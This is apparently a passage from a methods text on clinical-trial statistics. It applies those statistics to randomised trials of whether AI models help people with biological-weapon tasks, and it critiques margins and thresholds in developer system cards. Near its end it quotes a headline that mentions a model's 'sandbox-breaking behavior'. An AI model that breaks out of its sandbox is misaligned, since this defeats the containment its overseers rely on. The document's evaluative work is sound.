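Researchers can avoid lowering the threshold by testing the outcomes in a fixed order. They test each one at 0.05 and move on only if the previous one was significant. This works well if they guess the order correctly. In an example from the FDA, the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. The second result doesn't count, although it would have passed under Bonferroni. Counting it despite the first failure would bring back the original problem by giving the researchers two chances to succeed.

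No correction for multiple outcomes is needed if the treatment has to succeed on all of them. A migraine trial, for example, may require the drug to relieve both pain and each patient's most bothersome other symptom. This requirement lowers the trial's power. A trial with 80% power for each of two independent outcomes has only 64% power to succeed on both. The FDA doesn't let trials compensate by raising the significance threshold to 0.06 or 0.07.

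Researchers can also combine the outcomes into one. In *Methods for the analysis of multiple endpoints in small populations*, Ristl (2019) argues that in rare diseases the gain in power may be worth the loss of detail. Suppose a treatment improves each of five outcomes by 0.5 standard deviations, and the outcomes correlate at 0.3. With ten people per group, a test of the average of the five outcomes has 36% power, compared with 18% for one outcome alone and 6% for each outcome with a Bonferroni correction.

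A result for a combined outcome doesn't show which of its parts improved. In RENAAL, a trial of the drug losartan in people with diabetes and kidney disease, the main outcome was whichever of three events happened first. Of these first events, 52% were a doubling of blood creatinine (a sign of declining kidney function), 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. A drug could improve such an outcome mainly by affecting creatinine, so researchers should always report the parts separately.

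*Resampling* methods use the correlation between outcomes. A computer repeatedly reassigns the participants to the two groups, keeping each person's five results together. Each time, it records the largest standardised difference on any of the five outcomes. The corrected p-value for hours slept is the share of reassignments in which this largest difference is at least as big as the one observed for hours slept.

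If all five outcomes were copies of each other, testing them all would require no correction. But moderate correlation loosens the threshold surprisingly little. At a correlation of 0.5, each outcome has to reach a p-value of about 0.012, compared with 0.010 under Bonferroni, and even at 0.9 it has to reach about 0.023. FDA warns that resampling usually needs large samples, because its assumptions are hard to check in small ones. The warning matters less if the resampling repeats the trial's own random assignment, because it then gives a valid test of whether the treatment affected anyone, whatever the sample size.

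| Method | Claim it protects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Holm | Each outcome called significant | Low power with many outcomes |
| Hochberg | Each outcome called significant | Can fail if outcomes are negatively correlated |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | The list of significant outcomes as a whole | No protection for a single item on it |
| Fixed order | Each outcome before the first failure | Nothing after the failure counts |
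| Resampling | Each outcome called significant | Little gain unless correlation is strong |
| One combined outcome | An effect on the combination | Doesn't show which part changed |
| Success required on every outcome | An effect on all of them | Low power |

In very small trials, correcting for several comparisons can also make a significant result impossible. With five people per group, the smallest two-sided p-value of a randomisation test is 0.008. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0083 for six comparisons and 0.0071 for seven, so with seven or more, no result can be significant. The most comparisons that still allow a significant result is one with four people per group and 23 with six. Holm's method has the same limits because its first step uses the same threshold. The resampling method above can still give a p-value of 0.008 with any number of outcomes, but only if the observed difference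 is larger than any other assignment would have produced on any outcome.

### Whether to correct at all

The epidemiologist Rothman (1990) argues against correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. Each test of a treatment that does nothing has the same 5% risk of a false positive, however many tests researchers run. Correction reduces these errors but causes researchers to miss more real effects. He also objects that correction treats chance as the first explanation for everything researchers observe, whereas science assumes that nature follows regular laws. Rothman would rather researchers follow some false leads than overlook important ones.

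Another objection is that correction makes the meaning of a result depend on what else the researchers tested. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) gives the example of a cancer drug tested on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, is for the Karnofsky index, a measure of how well patients function in daily life. After a Bonferroni correction it becomes 0.07. But colleagues who received and tested only the data on this index could call the same result significant. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* recommends simply describing which tests the researchers ran and why.

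Rothman goes too far in claiming that correcting for multiple comparisons makes sense only if one takes seriously the possibility that none of the effects is real. Frane replies that Bonferroni and many similar methods limit false positives even when some of the effects are real.

Regulators want correction because they have to decide whether to approve a drug. If a company could market a drug after success on any one of twenty independent outcomes, about 40% of useless drugs would qualify. Patients would take them, and there might never be another trial to reveal the mistake. When researchers publish all twenty results and retest the best one, a false positive leads only to an unnecessary second trial. Rothman's argument against correction is convincing for research of this kind, but it doesn't help someone who has to act on a single trial.

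The usual compromise is to name one primary outcome in the registered plan and test it at 0.05 without correction. In the FDA's scheme, companies formally test secondary outcomes only if the primary analysis succeeds, and they must control the error rate across primary and secondary outcomes together. All other outcomes are exploratory and need no correction, because they generally don't support conclusions. Pawitan and Sjölander note that researchers need no prior evidence to choose a primary outcome, as long as they declare it in advance. If the researchers had declared the Karnofsky index their primary outcome, its p-value of 0.007 would have needed no correction.

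### Subgroups

Researchers often want to know whether a treatment works better for some people than for others. Suppose a trial of the sleep course has 40 women and 40 men, half of each on the course. The estimated effect is 0.8 standard deviations for women (p = 0.016) and 0.3 for men (p = 0.35). The difference between the two effects is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.45 and a p-value of 0.27, so the trial provides little evidence that women and men respond differently. The separate p-values for women and men don't show that the course works only for women.

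Comparing the effects in two subgroups directly is called an *interaction test*. Comparing their p-values instead is very unreliable. If a treatment works equally well for everyone and the whole trial has 80% power, splitting the participants into two equal subgroups leaves each with only about 51% power. In about half of such trials, one subgroup will show a significant effect and the other won't. With five equal subgroups, there is a 43% chance that the treatment appears to harm at least one of them, even though it helps them all.

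When two subgroups are the same size, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference between subgroups (an interaction) as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect. Kelly and colleagues also advise this fourfold increase. An interaction half as large as the overall effect takes sixteen times as many participants, so a trial planned with 64 people per group would need over a thousand per group.

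Small trials can rarely show that an effect differs between subgroups. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to name a few meaningful subgroups in advance, such as beginners and experts. They also ask them to use interaction tests and to say if the study is too small for those tests. The FDA generally treats subgroup results as descriptions of an effect already shown in the whole trial, and allows them on a drug's label without p-values. If the trial found no overall effect, a significant result in one subgroup is at most a reason to run another trial.

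### Looking at the data before the end

Trials often include *interim analyses*, looks at the data before the trial ends, so that patients don't continue on a harmful treatment or miss out on one that clearly works. Researchers set *stopping boundaries*, stricter thresholds for each look, to keep the false positive rate at 5%. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, that would stop a trial with up to 50 people per group and five looks. It uses the large-sample formula, so researchers should convert the boundaries to p-values and use a t-test for the first looks.

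| People per group so far | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 2.04 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| False positive rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's method applies the same p-value threshold, about 0.016, at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's method makes it nearly impossible to stop early but leaves the last threshold at 0.041, close to the usual one. To keep 80% power, the maximum size of the trial has to increase by about 23% with Pocock's method but only 3% with O'Brien and Fleming's. O'Brien and Fleming's method is usually better for a small trial, which can seldom justify an early conclusion. A trial that stops after ten people per group under Pocock's rule will report an effect of at least 1.08 standard deviations, even if the true effect is half that.

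Unplanned looks raise the error rate in the same way, and researchers may not even notice that they are taking them. Pawitan and Sjölander describe a scientist who collects 100 observations and intends to collect 100 more if the first result isn't significant. To keep the error rate at 5%, both tests need a threshold of 2.18 standard errors instead of 1.96. A first result of 2.1 standard errors then isn't significant, even though the scientist hasn't collected the second hundred observations. This follows from the definition of an error rate, which covers everything the researchers would have done in repeated studies, though Pawitan and Sjölander find it disturbing.

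This kind of stopping is easy with training runs, because a lab can train two more models whenever the result isn't yet significant. If it continues without limit, it will eventually find a significant effect even when the method is useless. Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents this, as does fixing in advance when to look at the data and the significance threshold for each look.

### OpenAI's test of GPT-4 and biological threats

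An uplift trial showed that correcting for multiple comparisons can also make a possible danger harder to see. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each cohort was randomly assigned to use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked on five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The researchers compared accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty. Expert graders who didn't know which participants had GPT-4 scored the first three.

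On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and average completeness by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI tested each metric on each task in each cohort, with a Bonferroni correction, and found no significant difference. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called the result good news, "sort of". OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

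The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the Bonferroni correction. He argued that it is meant for searching data without a clear hypothesis, and that this study had an obvious one, that access to the model makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that a non-significant result from groups of 25 can't prove that there is no danger.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces the power of a small study. Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test at that threshold has about 8% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, compared with 54% for a single test at 0.05.

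His first point is only partly convincing. A test of total accuracy needs no correction if the researchers chose it beforehand, but OpenAI's report lists five metrics without naming a primary one. Total accuracy may have been the obvious choice, but completeness would also have been defensible, and readers can't tell which OpenAI would have emphasised if only one had been significant.

Some of his other evidence is weaker than he suggests. More experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, which he compares to tossing five coins and getting all tails, a chance of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, and if their results on different tasks correlate at 0.5, the chance rises to 1 in 6. On one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Fisher's exact test gives this difference a p-value of 0.35.

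The strongest part of his argument is that errors have different consequences in drug trials and AI evaluations. A false positive about a drug puts a useless product on the market, while a false positive about a dangerous AI capability leads to unnecessary precautions. A false negative about such a capability could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI itself wrote that false negatives may be much worse than false positives in evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

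As a rough calculation, suppose GPT-4 is equally likely to raise experts' total accuracy by half a standard deviation or not at all. A test at 0.05 misses a real effect 46% of the time. A test at 0.001 misses it 92% of the time, but reduces false alarms from 5% to 0.1%. The stricter test is better only if a false alarm is more than about nine times as bad as a missed danger. If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, even a threshold of 0.20 would have less than half the expected loss of a threshold of 0.05.

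If the company tested each of the 50 comparisons at 0.05 and they were independent, a harmless model would set off at least one false alarm 92% of the time, and the company would soon learn to ignore the alarms. It would be better to choose one outcome in advance and a threshold that reflects the harm done by false alarms and by missed dangers. Marcus asked for something similar, a larger study of experts with a single registered test.

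The study is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is far behind current models. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk category for biology. OpenAI wrote in a post on its preparations that it wasn't acceptable to wait for a biological threat event before deciding on safeguards.

### A stricter threshold for claims about AI

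Kelly and colleagues defend their threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI by arguing that early studies set precedents for a young field and that researchers have many ways to analyse their data. They would allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for registered studies with more than a thousand people per group. They also want researchers to treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence and to describe results as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of "significant" or "not significant".

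With the usual formula, keeping 80% power at the stricter threshold takes about 70% more participants:

$$\frac{(2.81+0.84)^2}{(1.96+0.84)^2} = 1.70.$$

Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and adding enough participants to keep power at 80%, would reduce the false positives among the 100 treatments from four to 0.4 while still finding 16 of the 20 that work. Without the extra participants, power would fall to about 50%, and researchers would find only about ten. A trial with five units per group that uses a randomisation test could never meet the lower threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.008.

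If trials stay small, the 0.005 threshold also makes significant results overestimate the true effect by more. With ten people per group, the observed difference has to exceed 1.43 standard deviations to reach the threshold, which is nearly three times a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations.

Genetics provides a precedent for a strict significance threshold. Pawitan and Sjölander describe how researchers spent years testing individual genes for links to complex diseases, but others could replicate few of the findings. Studies of the whole genome now use a threshold of 0.00000005, which few dispute. But each of those studies runs about a million tests, far more than an uplift trial with one registered outcome.

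A threshold of 0.005 seems reasonable for claims that a product makes people more productive, since companies have an incentive to publish positive results and others may rely on them for years. It is a poor default for studies of dangerous capabilities, because it would repeat the problem with OpenAI's correction. It also does not reduce bias.

### The best of ten variants

AI researchers can make many comparisons more quickly than doctors can. A lab that tests a new training method on six benchmarks, with four prompts and at five *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved during training), has 120 results. If the method does nothing, about six will be significant at 0.05.

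More often, the lab runs no formal tests and reports the variant with the highest score. That score will be too high on average even if all the variants are equally good, as with the ten prompts in the earlier example. If chance errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the excess is about 0.6 standard errors with two variants, 1.2 with five, 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred. If the lab uses the same questions for every variant and the scores correlate at 0.75, the excess is half as large.

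The comparison with a rival is then unfair. If the lab compares the best of ten checkpoints with a single score for an equally good older model, using separate questions for each, the new model will appear significantly better 14% of the time instead of 2.5%. Dividing the significance threshold by ten would correct for this, but readers can do that only if they know how many variants the lab tried. Labs should therefore log every variant they score, including those they abandon.

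A better remedy, as with prompts, is to choose the winner on one set of questions and score it again on another. The second score has no selection error, because chance errors in the first set don't carry over. For a training method, the second test needs new runs from new seeds as well as new questions. Medicine's compromise is similar, with an exploratory stage followed by one confirmatory test, but this usually costs an AI lab much less than a hospital.

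When researchers test for danger, they may want to measure the best of many prompts, since an attacker would also try many. They should still score that prompt again on new questions. Otherwise they will overstate what an attacker could achieve, and the error will grow with the number of prompts they try.

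## Showing that an effect is absent or too small to matter

When AI developers test a model for danger, they usually hope to find that it makes no difference. Drug companies sometimes want a similar result, for example that a cheap treatment works as well as an expensive one. A non-significant p-value can't establish either claim.

In the uplift trial of thirty biology students, half have an AI model. If the AI group scores 0.2 standard deviations higher than the control group, with a p-value of 0.59, the 95% interval runs from −0.55 to 0.95. The result is compatible with no effect, but also with an effect that would lift an average student above 83% of the control group.

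Treating non-significance as proof of absence would also reward bad research. Researchers who hope to find an effect have a reason to recruit enough people and measure carefully. But if finding no significant difference were enough to show that a model was safe, a company could pass almost any model by testing it on six people.

### Testing against a margin

To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers first fix a *margin* in advance, which is the largest effect that would still not matter. They then reverse the usual burden of proof by assuming that the true effect is larger than the margin, and they drop this assumption only if the data are inconsistent with it.

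To show this, researchers compare the confidence interval with the margin. In an *equivalence* test, the whole interval has to lie between minus the margin and plus the margin. In a *non-inferiority* test, researchers want to know only whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than the margin, so only the unfavourable end of the interval has to lie within the margin. Tests of dangerous AI capabilities are similar, because only the upper end of the interval for uplift has to be below the margin.

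The large sleep trial described earlier, with an interval from −1 to 7 minutes, would pass an equivalence test with a margin of fifteen minutes. So would a trial with an interval from 1 to 7 minutes, even though its result is statistically significant.

The earlier formula, with the margin in place of the effect to be detected, gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance that the upper end of the interval falls below the margin. An equivalence test needs more people because both ends of the interval have to lie inside the margin.

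| Margin (standard deviations) | People per group, one end inside | People per group, both ends inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 84 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 525 |

These numbers assume that the true effect is zero. If the true effect is half the margin, the numbers in the middle column quadruple. With ten people per group, the interval extends 0.94 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so researchers couldn't rule out a large effect even if both groups had the same average.

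### How to justify a margin

The margin should depend on the decision the study will inform. In medicine, patients and doctors have to find the possible loss acceptable. The loss also has to be clearly smaller than the benefit of the standard treatment, or a useless treatment could pass.

Suppose a clinic wants to replace the sleep course with a cheaper online version. Earlier trials found that the course adds 1.0 hour compared with the leaflet, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.4. Cautious researchers would count on only 0.6 hours. If they allow the online version to lose at most half of that, the margin is 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes. With a standard deviation of 1.6 hours, the trial needs about 450 people per group, compared with 41 to detect an effect of one hour.

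The small losses allowed in successive trials can add up to the whole benefit. If the clinic later replaces the online version with an app, and the app with a chatbot, and tests each only against its predecessor, all three trials could succeed despite a total loss of 54 minutes. Comparing every new version with the original course prevents this.

An uplift trial has no benefit to preserve, so its margin has to come from an estimate of harm. A ratio alone isn't enough for this, because doubling a success rate of 1 in 1,000 adds one success per thousand people who try, while doubling a rate of 20% adds 200. Researchers therefore also need a rough idea of how many people would try and how many would succeed without AI.

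Researchers trying to show that an effect is absent or too small to matter have to be more careful with dropouts and rule-breaking than in an ordinary trial. Both problems shrink the measured effect, which makes it harder to show an effect but easier to show that there isn't one. Analysing everyone as assigned is therefore not automatically the cautious choice. Researchers should also estimate the effect among people who followed the rules, and be wary if only one of the two analyses stays inside the margin.

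### Could the study have found an effect?

Even an interval inside the margin doesn't show that an effect is too small to matter if the study couldn't have detected one. If a task is so hard that nobody succeeds in either of two groups of a hundred, Newcombe's interval for the difference runs only from about −4 to 4 percentage points. The result would be the same if a model had helped people through nine of the task's ten steps and they had all failed the last one.

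A *positive control* is a treatment already known to work, which researchers include to check that the study can detect an effect. In an uplift trial, a third group could have an experienced biologist to answer its questions. If that group did no better than the control group, researchers could conclude little about AI from the trial, because even expert help made no visible difference. In a drug trial, researchers comparing a new drug with a standard one may add a placebo group for the same reason. If withholding treatment would be unethical, they have to rely on earlier trials in similar patients showing that the standard drug worked better than a placebo.

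A positive control requires an extra group, which is a lot to add to a small study. A pilot can at least show whether the tasks are so hard that nearly everyone fails or so easy that nearly everyone succeeds, since either can hide a real effect. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a study in a real laboratory that found no evidence of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet, so a helpful model had little room to improve the results.

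### No successes in twenty attempts

Suppose twenty novices try a laboratory procedure with an AI model and none of them succeeds. If each has the same probability of success $p$, and their attempts are independent, all twenty fail with probability $(1-p)^{20}$. The upper limit for $p$ is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} = 0.139.$$

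The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 14%, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 17%.) For small $p$, the natural logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the one-sided limit is roughly $3/n$.

| Attempts without a success | Exact upper limit | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
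| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

To show that a success rate is below 1%, researchers need about 300 independent attempts with no successes. Twenty attempts by the same four people would count for less than twenty independent attempts, because repeated measurements of the same person are generally not independent.

Comparing two groups is even harder. If nobody succeeds in either of two groups of twenty, the interval for the difference runs from −16 to 16 percentage points. The ratio of the two success rates can't be estimated, and the data don't rule out any value for it.

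### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest published trial of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory, illustrates these problems. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used only harmless materials and separated the tasks so that participants never carried out the whole process.

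An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use large language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The first group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's laptops, and only four people in that group reported using any.

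Participants knew which group they were in, but the assessors didn't. Two couriers collected samples labelled with secret codes, and staff assessed samples from both groups together. Instruments measured most of the outcomes. The researchers registered the trial before it started, and registered the detailed analysis plan later, before anyone saw results by group.

The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. To calculate the sample size, the researchers used pilot simulations with assumed success rates for each task. These implied that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete all three, in which case a one-sided test would have 90% power with about 75 people per group. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

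The actual rates were much lower still, with 4 of 77 people (5.2%) in the AI group and 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group completing the sequence. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided p-value was high, at 0.759, because the test was only for a benefit of AI and the small difference favoured the internet group.

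With so few successes, the trial had little power. Hong and colleagues calculate that at the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, the power was about 36% if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them. They had registered a z-test but switched to Fisher's exact test before unblinding, because the z-test is unreliable with so few successes. Fisher's test is stricter, and its power for the same two effects is only about 24% and 59%. About three in four such trials would therefore miss a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 12%.

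The researchers also changed the criterion for producing a virus. After the study but before unblinding, they lowered the required amount to a fifth because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original amount. Nobody making the decision knew the results by group, so they couldn't have chosen the new criterion to favour one. The change still altered the primary outcome, and the guidelines by Kelly and colleagues would require both the original and the modified analysis.

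### Cell culture and the pooled estimate

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. The table shows the result for all participants, grouped as assigned, and for the 128 who met the attendance requirement or finished all five tasks.

| People analysed | AI group | Internet group | Risk ratio | 95% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone as assigned | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.059 |
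| Met the attendance requirement | 51 of 64 (80%) | 40 of 64 (63%) | 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.63 | 0.025 |

The two estimates are nearly the same, although only one is significant at 0.05. The planned main analysis rightly included everyone, because attendance comes after the draw and may depend on the treatment. Cell culture was also one of four secondary outcomes, which the researchers tested without a correction. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and neither result would pass. However, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days). Overall, the results are suggestive evidence that AI helped with this task.

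Because few people completed the other tasks, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five in a hierarchical model. They estimated that AI access would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. If the posterior is roughly normal on a log scale, the probability that AI at least doubles the success rate is about 13%.

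The credible interval for a single new task (0.74 to 2.62) and the confidence interval for the primary outcome (0.24 to 2.62) have the same upper limit by coincidence. The confidence interval concerns people who completed all three core tasks and depends on nine successes. The credible interval depends on the results of all five tasks, the choice of model and the prior. The matching limits therefore do not mean that one analysis confirmed the other.

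The ratio for one task can't be used as the ratio for a sequence of tasks. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the rate of completing all three by about 2.9. For the three core tasks together, the researchers' model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. For each task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

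### What the trial supports

Hong and colleagues conclude that AI models from mid-2025 "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". Whether that is right depends on how large an increase counts as substantial. They designed the trial to detect a benefit and didn't set a margin, so any test against one is post hoc.

The interval for the difference in completion runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. It excludes the 21.6-point increase that the researchers had planned for, and would lie inside a margin of ten points. But they had also expected AI to roughly double the success rate, and the interval for the ratio, which is based on the same nine successes, doesn't exclude that.

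The absolute difference is also less reassuring than it looks, because few people in either group could complete such hard tasks in eight weeks. The trial had no positive control to show whether any kind of help would have raised the completion rate. The cell-culture result suggests that the trial could detect help with an easier task.

| Claim | Support from the trial |
|---|---|
| AI had no effect on completing the sequence | None; the interval allows large effects in both directions |
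| AI didn't raise completion by 21.6 points under these conditions | Good |
| AI didn't double the completion rate | Weak; the interval includes a doubling |
| AI helped novices grow cells | Suggestive |
| AI helped novices get further within the tasks | Suggestive, from an exploratory analysis |
| Current models give novices little help in a laboratory | None; the models date from mid-2025 |

The result also shouldn't be extended to other kinds of work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on biology tasks at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a model can be good at answering questions about an experiment without improving anyone's manual skill in the laboratory. But a developer who tested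 only laboratory skills could easily miss a large effect on planning, and vice versa.

### Uplift trials in system cards

AI companies publish *system cards*, documents that describe how they tested a new model and why they consider it safe to release. Some include uplift trials much smaller than the one by Hong and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, describes one by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute lists no such trial for the other six developers, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study in 2024.

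Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards (AI Safety Level 3), while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was released under the ordinary ones. The stricter safeguards are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that Anthropic described this as a precaution, because it couldn't clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 posed this risk. This follows the logic of a non-inferiority test, because the model is treated as dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise.

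By 2026, the trials used harder tasks. *Section 2*, a summary of the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview from April, reports that participants in a virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 may be less helpful than Opus 4.5, but chance differences between the groups could also explain the higher number of failures.

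The latest example is Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reported its release in November in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and the blogger thezvi's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes passages from its system card. Two scenarios had 16 participants each. In one, 13 participants said that they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

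These figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model, which a randomised control group is meant to show. The developers in METR's first trial got even the direction of the effect wrong. The feasibility scores are a more direct measure, but if sixteen independent reports all score 3 or below, up to 17% of such reports could score higher, by the exact bound for zero events. At least some participants worked in teams, so there were probably fewer than sixteen independent reports per scenario, which would put the limit above 17%.

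### A threshold that is hard to test

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risks, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In its *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It argues that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from the older Mythos 5.1 and still has several weaknesses that kept that model below CB-2.

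A specific weakness can be good evidence, since a model that fails at an essential step probably can't replace an expert. Comparing each model with the previous one has the same problem as the clinic's successive replacements, because several modest improvements can add up to a large one. Each model must therefore also be compared with the threshold itself.

The threshold has also changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, CB-2 used to cover models that can "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift to such people but don't meet the new definition. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of an earlier system card, thezvi objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach.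 Anthropic may have good reasons for the change, but moving a margin after seeing results from models close to it weakens any claim that those results fall within it.

Neither wording gives a number to compare with a confidence interval. In his review of Mythos 5.2, thezvi asks what result would have been high enough to cross the threshold. To answer that, Anthropic would have to name an outcome, such as the share of teams whose plans experts judge feasible, and the highest value it would accept.

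Developers have good reason to withhold the tasks and the grading rubric, which could help an attacker. Even Hong and colleagues had an advisory board assess the risks of publishing their trial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the scope of redactions among the changes to its safety policy. But group sizes, averages, standard deviations and margins would be of little use to an attacker, and without them readers can't check a claim that an effect is small. Outside reviewers could examine the tasks and the rubric in confidence.

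### Can ten people per group show that a model is safe enough?

Suppose graders score plans from 0 to 100. Ten people with only the internet average 25 points and ten people with a model average 50, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. The ratio of the averages is 2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 4.4. This interval contains every value $R$ for which the AI group's average doesn't differ significantly from $R$ times the control group's. If the company had set its margin at a threefold increase, it couldn't conclude that the model's effect was below the margin, because the interval includes 3.

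The ratio is so uncertain partly because its denominator, the control group's average, has a standard error of 6.3 points. With the same AI group average, the ratio would have been 2.6 if the control average had been 19 points instead of 25, and 1.6 if it had been 31.

The table shows how often a trial like this would put a model below a threefold threshold, meaning the whole interval lies below 3.

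| True ratio | People per group | Chance of showing that the ratio is below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no uplift) | 10 | about 66% |
| 2 | 10 | about 22% |
| 2 | 51 | about 80% |

With some luck, a trial with ten people per group can show that the true ratio is below the threshold of 3 if the model gives no help, but it will usually fail to show this if the model doubles people's scores. An observed ratio below 3 isn't enough, because if the true ratio were exactly 3, about half of all trials would still find a lower one.

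A larger trial would still measure only what its participants managed to get out of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so those novices weren't getting the most from the models. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Determined attackers might spend months learning to use a model well. A developer who runs a trial with contractors who have two days to work should allow for this by training them thoroughly or choosing a stricter margin.

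Developers could also share the cost of larger trials. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes standardised task libraries as one emerging solution to the problems of such studies. Shared tasks would make it easier to pool small trials of the same model.

A company that can't run a large enough trial before release can still do what Anthropic did with Opus 4 and apply the stricter safeguards until it has shown that they are unnecessary. The drawback is that safeguards also block legitimate research. The evidence for doing without them may be getting weaker as models improve. In September 2026, the American radio station WDBO reported Anthropic's view that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its current models, the company said the evidence was "no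 longer certain".

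## Comparing AI models on a small set of tasks

Two AI models can both attempt the same forty programming problems, so researchers comparing them don't need to randomly assign each problem to one model. The uncertainty in the comparison comes from the choice of problems and the randomness in each answer.

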